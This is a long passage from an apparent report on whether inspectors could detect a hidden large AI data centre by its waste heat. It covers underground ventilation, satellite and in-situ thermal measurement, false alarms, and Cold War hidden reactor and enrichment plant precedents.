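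A larger exchanger could keep the site at full power on the hotter day, but the air could then warm by only about 10 °C, so the flow would have to increase to nearly 25,000 cubic metres per second. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of the flow, so pushing that much air through the same shafts would take about 43 MW instead of 12.8 MW.

Placing the heat exchangers deeper makes cooling harder on hot days, because air warms as it descends. Air that enters a 300-metre shaft at 35 °C would reach the chamber at about 38 °C if the walls did not cool it. With the 5 °C approach assumed earlier for a good dry cooler, the coolant would reach the racks at 47 °C, 2 °C above their limit, so the site would have to slow its chips or run chillers.

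The weather has less effect in the South Dakota mine. *Deep Underground Science and Engineering Laboratory* explains that compression and evaporation steady the air's temperature on the way down. The example site's much greater airflow would have less contact with the shaft walls, so its temperature would vary more with the weather.

Exhaust that drifts back into the intakes causes a further loss. The recirculated air is already warm, and each pass through the coolers warms it again. If a fraction *r* of the intake air is exhaust, then:

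*warming of the intake air = 15 °C × r ÷ (1 − r)*

At 10% recirculation, the intake air is 1.7 °C warmer than the outdoor air. At 25% it is 5 °C warmer, which would reduce the site's capacity by about a quarter on a 25 °C day. Ordinary dry coolers have this problem when wind blows their exhaust down towards neighbouring units. An underground site releases its exhaust through fewer openings, so their distance from the intakes and the wind direction matter more. An inspector could expect two separate groups of openings, one for intake and one for warm exhaust.

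### Can the surrounding rock absorb the heat?

It might seem that a site deep in a mountain could leave its heat in the rock and avoid most of the ventilation. Suppose that it warmed a million cubic metres of rock by 20 °C. At 2.2 megajoules per cubic metre for each degree, the rock would hold:

*1,000,000 × 2.2 × 20 = 44,000,000 megajoules*

At 300 MW, that is about 41 hours of output.

Getting the heat into the rock that quickly is the harder problem. *Rapid Depresurizations* (2013), a paper on gas storage in salt caverns, calculates that a temperature change penetrates about 3 metres into salt in a month. Ordinary rock conducts heat less well than salt, and in 41 hours the heat would move only about 0.4 metres into it. To warm a million cubic metres of rock in that time, the air would have to touch about 2.6 million square metres of rock surface. Tunnels 10 metres wide and 10 metres high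 would have to be 65 kilometres long in total to provide that much surface.

Underground railway tunnels normally have a modest heat load. *Heat balance model for long-term prediction of the thermal regime* (2020) models a subway tunnel with heat sources of 20 to 60 watts per metre. At 60 watts per metre, the example site would need 5,000 kilometres of tunnel. Even at these low loads, the modelled tunnel is clearly warmer without ventilation than with it.

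Broken rock has far more surface area than a tunnel wall. Creighton, a nickel mine in Ontario, already conditions its air by drawing all of its intake, about 800 cubic metres per second, through roughly a cubic kilometre of broken rock. *Natural Heat Exchanger Engineering Technology (NHEET) Public Report* (Gareau, Hutchison and colleagues, 2023) puts the rock's capacity at 18 MW of cooling and 16 MW of heating. This method has allowed the company to mine more than 2.5 kilometres down without refrigeration.

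Creighton's rock works because summer air warms it and winter air cools it again. A data centre would upset that balance. A solid cubic kilometre of rock would warm by about 4 °C a year if it absorbed all the example site's heat, so in principle it could keep absorbing that heat for several years. But the site's air flow is 20 times Creighton's, and Gareau and colleagues consider even the existing system too large to be worth copying. They also tested whether builders could fracture solid rock to make a similar store, and early results suggested that it would resist air flow too much to be economical.

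A smaller bed of broken rock could still absorb some heat on a hot afternoon and release it overnight, but it would save little electricity. In a simulation with July weather from Sudbury, Ontario, an engineered bed provided 5.6 units of cooling for each unit of energy it used, only slightly better than the chiller with a COP of 5 assumed for the example site.

### How existing underground sites remove heat

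The closest published precedent is the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE), in the South Dakota mine. *Long-Baseline Neutrino Facility (LBNF) and Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE)* (2016) describes a design for caverns about 1,480 metres down. Chillers cool the equipment and transfer the heat to water, which nozzles spray into the mine's exhaust air. The air enters at about 20 °C and leaves at no more than 35 °C, a maximum rise of about 15 °C, which is also the rise assumed for the example site.

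The design removes 2.5 MW of heat, less than 1% of the example site's 300 MW load. It needs 67 to 137 cubic metres of air per second, depending on the intake air temperature. The upper figure agrees with the heat-flow formula, and multiplying it by 120 gives almost exactly the example site's flow. Airflow therefore scales with heat load as expected, but nobody seems to have published a design of this kind for hundreds of megawatts.

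DUNE's cooling also uses considerable energy. Sanford Underground Research Facility's *SURF Electrical Infrastructure* (2025) projects that the experiment will draw 5 to 6 MW in operation, including about 1.6 MW for chillers and other cooling. AI racks that accept 45 °C coolant should need much less refrigeration.

Military bunkers also have to remove heat, but on a similarly small scale. According to *Pinetree Line Miscellaneous*, the US command bunker inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, has six backup generators of 1,750 kW each, or 10.5 MW in total. The bunker uses a 17,000-cubic-metre water reservoir as a heat sink, according to the Wikipedia article *Cheyenne Mountain Complex*. Warmed by 20 °C, that water could absorb 10.5 MW for about a day and a half, which would suit a bunker that had to seal itself off briefly. It could absorb the example site's heat for only 79 minutes.

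Commercial underground data centres are either cooled by water, as Lefdal is, or small:

- Trentino DataMine, in a working mine in the Italian Dolomites, has a capacity of 5 MW, according to Mining Digital's *Can a 5MW data centre thrive in a mine*.
- A demonstration site in Switzerland's Hagerbach Test Gallery has six racks and a capacity of 40 kW. Amberg Engineering, one of the partners, suggests cooling it with nearby natural water.

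Verne's data centre in former military tunnels near Pori, Finland, cooled its computer rooms with air but has begun switching to liquid. TechHQ's *Verne Global transitions its Finnish underground data center to liquid cooling* says the change could cut cooling energy by 10%, though Verne must still remove the heat from the tunnels.

### Warm exhaust, noise and warmed walls

The exhaust would leave the shafts about 15 °C warmer than the outside air. Unlike a cooling tower, a dry cooler adds no moisture, so its exhaust would not normally form a white cloud in cold weather, though exhaust from a spray chamber like DUNE's could. The warm air would rise and mix with the surrounding air, which would lower its temperature but not the total heat it carries. In a wind of 5 metres per second, the plume would be about 220 metres wide and 220 metres high by the time it had cooled to 1 °C above the surrounding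 air.

This plume would disappear within minutes of a shutdown, because the same wind carries air 3 kilometres in ten minutes. The exhaust could also melt the snow around the openings, leaving bare patches that would remain after the shutdown until the next snowfall.

Deep mines and underground railways also release warm air from shafts, so warm air alone is not proof of a data centre. An exhaust flow of 16,600 cubic metres per second would be much more unusual, since it is over five times what Resolution Copper plans for a very large and very hot mine.

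The fans would also be loud. The example site's fans would have a combined sound power of about 136 decibels without silencers, according to a common rule of thumb based on flow and pressure. Over open ground, that would produce a sound level of about 68 decibels 1 kilometre away, comparable to a nearby busy road. Silencers might reduce the noise by 20 to 30 decibels, and hills or forest would reduce it further. The noise would stop within minutes of the fans losing power.

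The shaft walls would hold their warmth much longer. After a year of operation, exhaust heat would reach about 6 metres into the rock, and the surface would be around 15 °C warmer than the rock's natural temperature. If the operator then sealed the shafts, a flat rock wall would lose half of that extra warmth over the following year. A narrow shaft would cool somewhat faster, because the heat spreads outwards into a growing volume of rock. If outside air kept flowing through the shafts, the surface might cool within days, but the rock a few metres in would stay measurably warmer for months.

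Inspectors would learn less about the amount of computing from these walls than from a warmed aquifer. The walls would absorb only about 1% of the site's heat in a year, and a 30 MW site with fewer shafts could warm its walls just as much. The depth of the warming would be more informative. It would reach only about 3 metres in the first three months, so inspectors could use it to estimate how long the site had run, with a model such as the one in *Heat Transfer in Underground Rail Tunnels* (2007), which follows the air temperature along a tunnel and the soil temperature outwards from its wall. They could compare the results with measurements from the intake shafts, whose walls would have been exposed to air from the same weather without the added 15 °C.

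## What thermal sensors and temperature measurements can detect

Waste heat warms whatever receives it, such as a stretch of river, a layer of rock or the ground around an air shaft. Satellites can measure some of that warming without the host state's permission, but only at the surface and through clear skies. Instruments in a river or well can detect much smaller changes, but verifiers need access to install them.

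### How a satellite measures temperature

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and more of it as the surface warms. At everyday temperatures, this radiation is strongest at wavelengths around 10 micrometres, about 20 times the wavelength of visible light. A thermal infrared sensor measures how much radiation arrives in a narrow band of wavelengths. Planck's law, which relates a surface's temperature to the radiation it emits at each wavelength, then gives the temperature.

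The raw measurement needs several corrections, which NASA's *Thermal Infrared Sensor (TIRS)* explains for Landsat, the US government's series of Earth-observation satellites. The instrument is warm enough to emit infrared itself, so scientists use a view of empty space to measure that emission and subtract it from the view of the Earth. They check the sensor's calibration against an onboard source of known temperature. The sensor records two bands, 10.6 to 11.2 and 11.5 to 12.5 micrometres. The atmosphere affects each band differently, so scientists can separate its effect from the temperature of the ground.

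Temperature estimates from thermal images must also allow for emissivity, which is how well a material radiates compared with a perfect emitter. Bare metal radiates poorly, so it looks colder than it is. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* includes a night-time thermal image of docks at Birkenhead, England, where buildings that probably have metal roofs look dark and small lakes look bright. Water has an emissivity close to 1, so its temperature is easier to measure than a roof's.

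However, water absorbs infrared so strongly at these wavelengths that almost all the infrared a sensor receives from it comes from the top few hundredths of a millimetre. Evaporation usually keeps this film a few tenths of a degree cooler than the water just below. A satellite can therefore detect a warm layer floating on the sea, but not the same layer trapped a metre down.

### The satellites available in December 2026

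Three properties determine what a thermal satellite can detect. Spatial resolution is the width of the ground that one pixel covers. Temperature sensitivity is the smallest temperature difference that stands out from the sensor's noise. Revisit time is the interval between opportunities to image the same place.

The last column of this table gives the extra warmth each sensor would record from a 50-metre square patch 5 °C warmer than its surroundings.

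| Instrument | Pixel width | Sensitivity | Revisit time | Recorded warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 0.07 °C (Landsat 9) | 8 days together | 1.25 °C in one pixel |
| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | 0.1 °C or better | about 4 days | 2.6 °C in one pixel |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | not listed by eoPortal | varies with orders | 5 °C in about 200 pixels |

The US Geological Survey's *ECCOE Landsat Quarterly Calibration and Validation Report* (2026) gives a figure for Landsat 9's noise, the scatter in its readings when it views a uniform source. Noise limits the satellite's sensitivity, but its accuracy also depends on calibration, which is uncertain by about 1% of the radiation measured, or roughly 0.7 °C. Neighbouring pixels share most of that calibration error, so comparing two places in one image is more reliable than comparing one place in two images.

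Both Landsat satellites were working at the end of 2025, although a fault stopped Landsat 9 from taking images for six days that October. Each satellite passes over the same place every 16 days. Their orbits are eight days apart, according to Barsi, Montanaro and colleagues in *Radiometric Performance of the Landsat Thermal Infrared Sensor Instruments*.

ECOSTRESS, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, had collected 620,000 scenes by spring 2026, at more than 230 a day, according to NASA's *ECOSTRESS April/May Community Updates Digest* (2026). The count on NASA's *Welcome to ECOSTRESS* has since passed 670,000. At 230 scenes a day, the extra 50,000 would take about seven months, so the instrument was probably still working in the autumn. It passes at different times of day, but the World Meteorological Organization's database entry, *Instrument*, lists its coverage as latitudes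 below about 52°, which excludes all of Scandinavia and most of Russia.

HotSat-2, which belongs to the British company SatVu, launched on 30 March 2026, and WMO's *Satellite* listed it as operational in July. Its predecessor failed after six months. A third satellite was in final testing when HotSat-2's first images appeared, according to the manufacturer, SSTL. SatVu hopes eventually to have ten satellites, which could photograph a place up to 20 times a day, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* (2026). Hydrosat (2026) has announced another thermal constellation, Osiris, with daily coverage.

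Clouds make the interval between useful images much longer, because a thermal sensor above them measures the cloud tops instead of the ground or water below. They cover about 67% of the Earth's surface at any time, according to *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026). The two Landsat satellites pass over a site about 46 times a year, so a site with average cloud cover would get around 15 clear images a year, and a cloudy coast would get fewer.

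### When the warm patch is smaller than a pixel

A pixel records roughly the average temperature of everything inside it. For the 50-metre patch and a Landsat pixel:

*5 °C × (50 × 50) ÷ (100 × 100) = 1.25 °C*

If the patch lies across the corner where four pixels meet, each records only about 0.3 °C. The US Geological Survey resamples Landsat's thermal images to a 30-metre grid, but this adds no detail.

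A rise of 1.25 °C is 18 times Landsat 9's noise, but an analyst could easily miss it on land. On a sunny day, paving can be 20 °C warmer than grass, so a car park of 625 square metres, with room for about 25 cars, would warm an otherwise grassy pixel by the same 1.25 °C. Wet soil, bare rock and slopes facing the sun also create differences of several degrees. Passing clouds add more by briefly cooling the ground in their shadow.

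Open water is more uniform, so a 1.25 °C rise is easier to see, especially at night. But near the shore, a pixel may contain both water and land, in proportions that change with the tide. A mudflat exposed at low tide on a sunny afternoon could look like a warm discharge.

### Power-station plumes measured from space

NASA lists mapping the thermal plumes of power stations among the purposes of Landsat's thermal sensor. Even much coarser instruments can detect large plumes. A team led by Danling Tang studied the Daya Bay nuclear power station in southern China using weather-satellite images with pixels 1.1 kilometres wide, taken from November 1997 to February 1999. In winter, the plume was about 1.5 °C warmer than the rest of the bay and stayed within a few kilometres of the plant. In summer and autumn, it was about 1 °C warmer and extended 8 to 10 kilometres along the coast.

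Only 342 of the 2,905 images (about 12%) were good enough for measurements, and the researchers already knew where the outfall was. The station generated about 1,800 MW of electricity, so it released roughly 12 times as much heat as the example site. Daya Bay is good evidence that satellites can monitor a large, known discharge, but weaker evidence that they could find a 300 MW one.

Finer sensors can detect smaller discharges. SSTL tested the HotSat camera at night on a light aircraft flying at 2,400 metres. One image, of an oil refinery at Ellesmere Port in England, shows warm water from a side channel mixing with a cooler river.

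Thermal images can also reveal when a plant is running. HotSat-2 photographed a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil, according to *First light, real insight* (2026) by SatVu, which sells such images. This may not work for hidden cooling, because a refinery has much hotter equipment than a data centre's water outlet.

### Surface warming around data centres

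The result of the largest study of data centres' effect on surface temperature probably has little to do with their waste heat. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026) used data from NASA's MODIS satellite sensors for 2004 to 2024, reconstructed on a 500-metre grid. The study started with more than 11,000 data centres, kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas, and had 6,733 data points after cleaning. For each site, it compared the surface temperature after opening with the average over the preceding years.

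The surface was 2.07 °C warmer on average, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1 °C. Changing the comparison period from one year to ten made almost no difference. The average rise was still 1 °C at 4.5 kilometres away. Marinoni and colleagues called this a "data heat island" and estimated that it could affect more than 340 million people.

The study assumes that heat from computing might warm the land, but it has no comparison group of other new buildings. Masley, a blogger who criticised it in detail, argues that the satellites mostly measured roofs and car parks that had replaced grass. If those surfaces are 20 °C warmer than grass, covering 25,000 square metres of a 500-metre pixel raises its average by 2 °C:

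*20 °C × 25,000 ÷ 250,000 = 2 °C*

A warehouse of the same size could produce the same reading. Fortune (2026) reports that other independent researchers also attribute much of the warming to building on vegetated land.

Masley then estimates that the heat from a 100 MW data centre, spread over a circle with a radius of 1.6 kilometres, would supply about 12.5 watts per square metre even if all of it reached the ground. The 1.5 °C of surface warming that the study found at that distance would take at least 15 watts per square metre. Most of the heat rises and blows away. Masley assumes that 2 to 5% reaches the ground, which would warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 °C, or 1 to 3% of the reported rise. The same method gives 0.06 to 0.15 °C for the example site.

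The 2 to 5% is an assumption, but the argument doesn't depend on its exact value. The timing is harder for Masley to explain, because the temperature jumps when the data centres open, whereas construction should warm the surface gradually. Masley suggests that the recorded opening dates may be inaccurate, but admits that the jump remains a mystery. Waste heat doesn't explain the jump well either, because operators usually fill a new data centre with servers over months or years.

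The smallest reported change is also odd because it means that none of the several thousand sites cooled. Monthly surface temperatures vary naturally from year to year, so some sites should have cooled by chance. This suggests that data processing may have affected the result. Matching data centres with warehouses built at the same time would be a much better test.

Air temperature measurements avoid the problem of mixed pixels. A headline on Feedbagel's *Study Finds Data Center Development Correlated with Heat Island Effects* describes separate field measurements in which waste heat warmed nearby neighbourhoods by up to 2.2 °C. Even if that figure is right, it applies to air near the site and would not make the warming easy to detect from orbit.

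### What satellites could detect at the example site

**Water.** Satellites can detect waste heat most easily in an enclosed lake. If the site's heat warmed 7.5 square kilometres of water by 1 °C, the plume would fill about 750 Landsat pixels and should be clear when compared with earlier images or a similar lake nearby. On an open coast like the one modelled at Rauma, where most of the warming was around 0.1 °C, natural variation in water temperature would hide it.

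A river's width limits what thermal sensors can detect. Analysts generally want a river to be at least three pixels wide, so that one pixel contains only water. That means 300 metres for Landsat and 210 metres for ECOSTRESS, but the river in the earlier example is 100 metres wide. HotSat-2 would fit about 28 pixels across it and might distinguish the warm strip along one bank. None of the three sensors would detect a discharge that stayed below the surface.

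**The ground.** A satellite has almost no chance of detecting a deep aquifer plume. Suppose the aquifer is 10 °C too warm and 50 metres down. Even after the decades that heat takes to reach the surface, the flow through rock of ordinary conductivity would be:

*2 watts per metre per °C × 10 °C ÷ 50 metres = 0.4 watts per square metre*

At the rate of surface heat loss Masley uses, the ground would be only 0.03 to 0.04 °C warmer. Shallow pipes are more promising targets for detection, because they could leave narrow warm lines that a sensor with 3.5-metre pixels might resolve.

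**Underground air cooling.** A thermal satellite would barely detect the warm exhaust, because its sensors use wavelengths at which air is nearly transparent. It would detect the shaft walls, grilles and ground that the exhaust had warmed. The example site's exhaust openings total about 1,740 square metres. If they were all in one Landsat pixel and 15 °C warmer than their surroundings, they would raise the pixel's reading by 2.6 °C. Spreading them over several pixels would reduce the signal in each.

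In a HotSat-2 image, the same openings could cover about 140 pixels, though a single shaft 6 metres across would fill only two. The contrast would be greatest on a cold night. On a summer afternoon, sunlit rock or paving could be hotter than the exhaust.

### Measurements in rivers, boreholes and wells

A river logger is a small battery-powered thermometer that can record the water temperature every few minutes for months. Investigators can place one logger upstream of a suspected discharge and another downstream, then use the heat-flow formula to calculate the heat added between them. The example site would warm a river carrying 200 cubic metres per second by 0.36 °C once the water had mixed.

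Cheap loggers are often accurate to only about 0.2 °C, so two of them could differ by more than the signal. Calibrating them side by side can reduce the error in the difference to perhaps 0.05 °C. This makes the heat estimate uncertain by:

*200,000 kg/s × 4.18 × 0.05 °C ≈ 42,000 kW, or 42 MW*

That is 14% of the site's output, before allowing for errors in the figure for the river's flow. Several loggers across the river close to the outfall would give a clearer signal. Verifiers would need access to the banks or help from an agency that already monitors the river. If the river crosses a border, a neighbouring state can measure its temperature downstream, although much of the signal may have faded there.

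A ship would usually have to come close to shore to detect the warm water. The modelled warming at Rauma fell to 0.1 °C within 2.5 kilometres, whereas territorial waters extend 12 nautical miles, or about 22 kilometres.

Fibre-optic sensing measures temperature along a whole cable instead of at single points. An instrument sends laser pulses down a glass fibre, which scatters a little of the light back. The relative brightness of two wavelengths in the scattered light depends on the temperature of the glass, and the time the light takes to return shows where along the fibre it was scattered. A cable 10 kilometres long, read at every metre, provides 10,000 measurements. A cable laid along a riverbed could locate an unknown outfall. A cable in a borehole can show which layers are warm, as those at Carleton College do. Verifiers would need permission to lay the cable and a secure, powered place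 for the instrument.

Monitoring wells are the best way to find heat in an aquifer, but they are poorly suited to searching a large region. After one year, the example site's plume might cover 7.6 square kilometres, or a circle about 3.1 kilometres across. To be sure of placing at least one well inside it, verifiers would need a grid of wells no more than 2.2 kilometres apart, so searching 10,000 square kilometres would take about 2,000 wells. Using existing wells would reduce the drilling, but each owner would have to allow access, and a well that ends above the warm aquifer would not detect the plume.

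### Baselines and false alarms

To tell whether a place is suspiciously warm, verifiers need a baseline of normal temperatures from earlier years or from similar places nearby. Landsat's thermal archive is free and goes back to the 1980s, so analysts can check how warm a lake was before anyone suspected it. Few rivers and aquifers have such long records, which is a reason to start measuring them before a treaty takes effect.

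Searching a whole country produces many false alarms even with a good baseline. A country of 500,000 square kilometres, about the size of Spain, fills 50 million Landsat pixels. If temperature variations follow a bell curve and analysts flag every pixel more than three standard deviations warmer than normal, they would flag about 67,000 pixels by chance alone in one complete set of images.

Requiring the same pixel to be too warm in three separate sets would remove nearly all of these errors if they were independent, but many are not. A new car park is warmer than the old grass in every sunny image, and draining a pond changes the temperature of that spot for years. Repeated images remove random noise, but somebody still has to investigate the lasting changes.

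A steady heat source is easier to detect because its signal remains when measurements are averaged. Suppose the difference between two river loggers varies naturally by 0.5 °C from day to day. If the days are independent, the error in the average of 100 days is:

*0.5 ÷ √100 = 0.05 °C*

The example site's 0.36 °C would then be seven times the error. A factory that produced the same heat on one day in five would add only 0.07 °C to the average. Averaging fifteen clear satellite images a year would reduce the error from the same natural variation to about 0.13 °C, which is enough to confirm a 1 °C plume but not a 0.1 °C one.

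### Distinguishing computing from other heat

Many ordinary sources release about 300 MW of heat. A power station that turns a third of its heat into electricity releases that much when it generates 150 MW of electricity. If three million people each produced 200 litres of sewage a day, and the treated water was 10 °C warmer than a near-freezing river, the sewage works could add about 290 MW to the river. Refineries, steelworks, paper mills and hot springs also discharge warm water.

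The pattern of heat output over time rules out some other sources. A large training run can use nearly constant power day and night for weeks, then stop within minutes. Sewage flow rises in the morning and evening, many factories slow down at weekends, and some power stations follow demand for electricity. Hot springs are steady but rarely stop suddenly, and their water often contains distinctive minerals. Steady heat is a useful clue but doesn't prove that the source is computing, because nuclear power stations and some chemical plants can run as steadily as a data centre. An AI site serving users may also have a daily cycle.

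Comparing a site's heat output with its electricity supply is a stronger test. A data centre gives off almost exactly as much heat as the electricity it draws, whereas a power station sends electricity out, and a factory that burns fuel can release far more heat than its power lines supply. If inspectors measured 300 MW of heat and 300 MW of incoming electricity, and found no production large enough to explain the power use, computing would be a likely explanation. They would need power records or access to the lines, and a hidden generator on the site would complicate the comparison.

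Even a perfect match would not show what the computers were doing, because cryptocurrency mining and ordinary cloud services turn electricity into heat in the same way as AI training. Inspectors would still have to examine the chips.

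## Hidden reactors as precedents, and what researchers conclude about hidden data centres

Nobody has publicly documented a hidden data centre of hundreds of megawatts, so the closest historical evidence comes from nuclear plants. Reactors also give off a lot of steady heat, and several states have built them in secret and cooled them with river or lake water. Declassified intelligence records and inspectors' reports show how outsiders found some of these sites and how much the cooling arrangements helped.

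### Krasnoyarsk-26, inside a mountain on the Yenisei

The Soviet government authorised a plutonium plant on the Yenisei in 1950, about 60 kilometres north-east of Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, explains that its three reactors stood in tunnels to protect them from an American nuclear attack. Engineers designed each reactor to produce 1,450 MW of heat, and operators later raised the output to about 2,000 MW.

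The first two reactors, which started in 1958 and 1961, passed river water straight through their cores and back into the Yenisei. Together they could reject about 4,000 MW, 13 times as much as the example site. The river there averages roughly 3,000 cubic metres per second, so that much heat would warm it by only about 0.3 °C once mixed. The third reactor ran from December 1963 to April 2010 and also supplied heat and electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia starts decommissioning plutonium-producing reactor*.

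American intelligence knew about the site years before any of the reactors ran. Lowenhaupt, in *Mission to Birch Woods*, recalls the evidence that reached the CIA's analysts:

- In early 1951 a defector reported that trainloads of mining equipment had gone there from East Germany, and took the project for a uranium mine.
- By 1952 every administrative centre in the area had vanished from the Soviet interior ministry's published annual list.
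- A German prisoner of war, who had spent several years on the construction, passed on hearsay about many kilometres of concrete-lined tunnels.
- In early 1957 the Americans recovered a camera balloon from the Aleutian Islands. Its photographs showed a new city and a vast mining operation.

A U-2 spy plane went to photograph the site that August and found it under heavy cloud.

*CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) summarises a CIA report in which a witness at the site in mid-1957 described "tremendous heat" rising from a lift shaft all day. The first reactor did not start until 1958, so the heat must have had another cause.

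By 1970 US analysts knew the surface of the complex well. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970) traces steam pipes and two 35-kilovolt power lines to the underground area. The analysts could not identify the purpose of one group of visible factory buildings, even though it had a cooling tower. As far as these accounts show, warm river water played no part in finding the plant.

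Soviet planners had worried about cooling from the start. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic project, wrote to Lavrenti Beria, the security chief in charge of it, about where to build the first plutonium complex, now called Mayak. In the letter, quoted in Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, Kurchatov expected water at about 80 °C in the cooling towers and feared that the steam would reveal the plant, especially in winter. A large lake could take the heat without towers. Others objected that a lake would be a landmark for enemy aircraft, but Kurchatov replied that the area had very many lakes of similar shape. The planners moved the plant to Lake Kyzyltash.

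So a state did once give up visible cooling equipment for secrecy, but the site did not stay hidden. Bukharin finds that by 1965 the United States had correctly identified every Soviet centre producing fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in weapons). Nobody can say how long the lake delayed this, because the Soviet Union also kept its closed nuclear cities off maps, banned flights over them and controlled who could leave.

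### Project 816, which never ran

In 1967 China began digging its own underground plutonium plant beside the Wu River, a tributary of the Yangtze, near Fuling. Soldiers excavated more than 20 kilometres of tunnels before the government cancelled the project in 1984. It declassified the site in 2002 and later opened part of it to tourists.

The river would have been the heat sink. The planned reactor's thermal power is uncertain, but China's first plutonium reactor, at Jiuquan, was designed for about 600 MW, which suggests a heat load of hundreds of megawatts or more. The planned reactor never ran, so there was never any warm water in the river for foreign intelligence services to find. The case shows that a state could excavate on this scale for 17 years without telling the public. It doesn't show whether foreign satellites detected the work, which matters more to verifiers, and it is unclear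 what foreign intelligence services knew before 2002.

### Al Kibar, a disguised building near the Euphrates

Syria's reactor was much smaller. *Syria Nuclear Overview*, by NTI, a US nuclear security non-profit, describes it as a partly built gas-cooled reactor of 25 MW thermal. Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007, before it had run. It had no cooling tower and was to be cooled with water from the Euphrates.

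When US officials presented their evidence in April 2008, they relied mainly on photographs taken at ground level and inside the building. Cooling became part of the evidence later, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, tried to establish what Israel had destroyed. Its inspectors visited once, in June 2008. IAEA (2011) concluded that the site's connections for cooling and treated water could have supported a reactor of the alleged type, and did not fit Syria's explanation of their purpose. According to NTI, the agency also considered the building's dimensions, the layout of the site and traces of nuclear material when it judged that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

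Even these water connections were open to dispute. *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site*, from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, reports the IAEA's finding that a pump house near the building had enough electrical power to cool a 25 MW reactor, but objects that the agency had overlooked a water treatment plant with its own older pipeline to the river. A pump of the right size for a reactor could also serve other uses.

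The matter was settled only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and its successor let inspectors dig. They visited on 29 August 2026, and the IAEA confirmed that the excavated cooling infrastructure was "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Samples from 2024 had already contained uranium particles. The IAEA then formally established that Syria had failed to declare a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*). Its director general, Rafael Grossi, called the reactor near complete (Zappei and Colborne, 2026).

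Nearly 19 years passed between the bombing and the inspectors' firm finding. An intelligence service may be convinced long before an international body can prove anything, so enforcement under a treaty that required proof might come far too late.

### Yongbyon, where the cooling tower came down

North Korea's oldest plutonium reactor, at Yongbyon on the Kuryong River, produces about 25 MW of heat. US satellites photographed its construction in the early 1980s, several years before it started in 1986. It had an ordinary cooling tower, and vapour above the tower helped analysts tell when the reactor was running.

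In June 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower as part of a disarmament deal. When it restarted the reactor in 2013, it used river water for cooling instead. Analysts could still monitor the reactor, though with more difficulty, by watching the outfall for flowing water and melted ice.

A newer reactor beside it, of roughly 100 MW thermal, is the precedent closest in size to the example site. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, but from October 2023 it observed a strong outflow from this reactor's cooling system. In December Grossi said the water was warm, a sign that the chain reaction had begun. This is good evidence that distant observers can learn from a modest discharge. It is weaker evidence that they could find an unknown site, because they already knew which building and outfall to watch.

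### How far the comparison goes

| | Heat compared with the example site | What first exposed it | Role of cooling evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk-26 | about 20 times (three reactors at full power) | Defector, former prisoner, missing place names, balloon photographs | None known in the discovery |
| Project 816 | perhaps twice as planned, none in practice | Unclear | None from heat |
| Al Kibar | one twelfth as planned, none in practice | Ground photographs central to the published case | Supported the identification |
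| Yongbyon | one twelfth (old reactor), one third (new) | Satellite images of construction | Shows when reactors run |

Cooling is not known to have led outsiders to the site in any of these cases. However, four cases are too few to support a general rule, and two of the plants never produced any heat.

A reactor makes its own heat from a small amount of fuel, so it can run with only a modest electricity supply. The example data centre needs a continuous 300 MW from power lines or a generator, so verifiers can look for a large power supply that the Krasnoyarsk reactors did not need.

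Unlike a reactor, a data centre emits no radioactive material. Cooling water from the Krasnoyarsk reactors carried radioactive sodium, phosphorus, chromium and zinc into the Yenisei. *Migration of radioactive contaminants discharged into the Yenisei river* (2002) describes regular measurements as far as 890 kilometres downstream, and *Releases of Radionuclides to Surface Waters at Krasnoyarsk-26 and Tomsk-7* (Waters, Compton and colleagues, 1999) notes that traces reach the Arctic Ocean. Water from a data centre is only warmer than the river, and that difference disappears as it cools.

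A uranium enrichment plant is a better match than a reactor. The early Soviet plants used compressors to pump uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, and nearly all the electricity the compressors drew became heat. Lowenhaupt estimates that in 1957 the plant near Tomsk was about a sixth the size of the American plant at Oak Ridge, which drew about 2,000 MW. If power scaled with size, the Tomsk plant drew about 330 MW, close to the example site.

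The CIA found the plant with the help of a German prisoner of war and a fur hat. The prisoner, a tailor, had watched some 12,000 convict labourers pass through a nearby camp in 1949, and a supervisor had mentioned an atomic plant. The hat, which belonged to an ethnic German who had lived in Tomsk, had 50 parts per billion of uranium on its surface, slightly enriched in the isotope used for weapons. On 21 August 1957, a U-2 photographed the plant at the location the tailor had given, along with a power station of about 400 MW that was still being expanded. An AI site would not leave uranium traces, but it would still need a large workforce and power supply.

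By 1965, Bukharin writes, US intelligence had found the enrichment plants and had reasonably accurate estimates of the power going into them, from aerial images and analysis of the grid. It did not know how efficiently the plants used that power, so its estimates of how much enriched uranium they produced remained very uncertain.

US intelligence also missed a change of technology. The Soviet Union had been running a pilot plant since 1957 with centrifuges, which need far less electricity, and it finished a full industrial plant in 1964. That year, US intelligence judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely. Verifiers who estimate computing power from megawatts face the same difficulty whenever new chips do more work per watt.

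Cooling equipment can mislead in the same way. *Somewhere in Siberia*, a CIA account of a Soviet reactor film shown in Geneva, describes how analysts estimated the reactor's heat from its cooling towers. Three towers removing 200 MW each, plus 100 MW of electricity, implied an efficiency of about 15%, but other figures had suggested 22%. The analysts wondered whether the Russians had lied. If the film showed the Tomsk reactor that Diakov calls EI-2, its design power was only 400 MW, which would make the higher efficiency more plausible. The towers may have had spare capacity, since operators later tripled the reactor's power. A cooling system's capacity is an upper limit on a site's heat output, which may be much lower.

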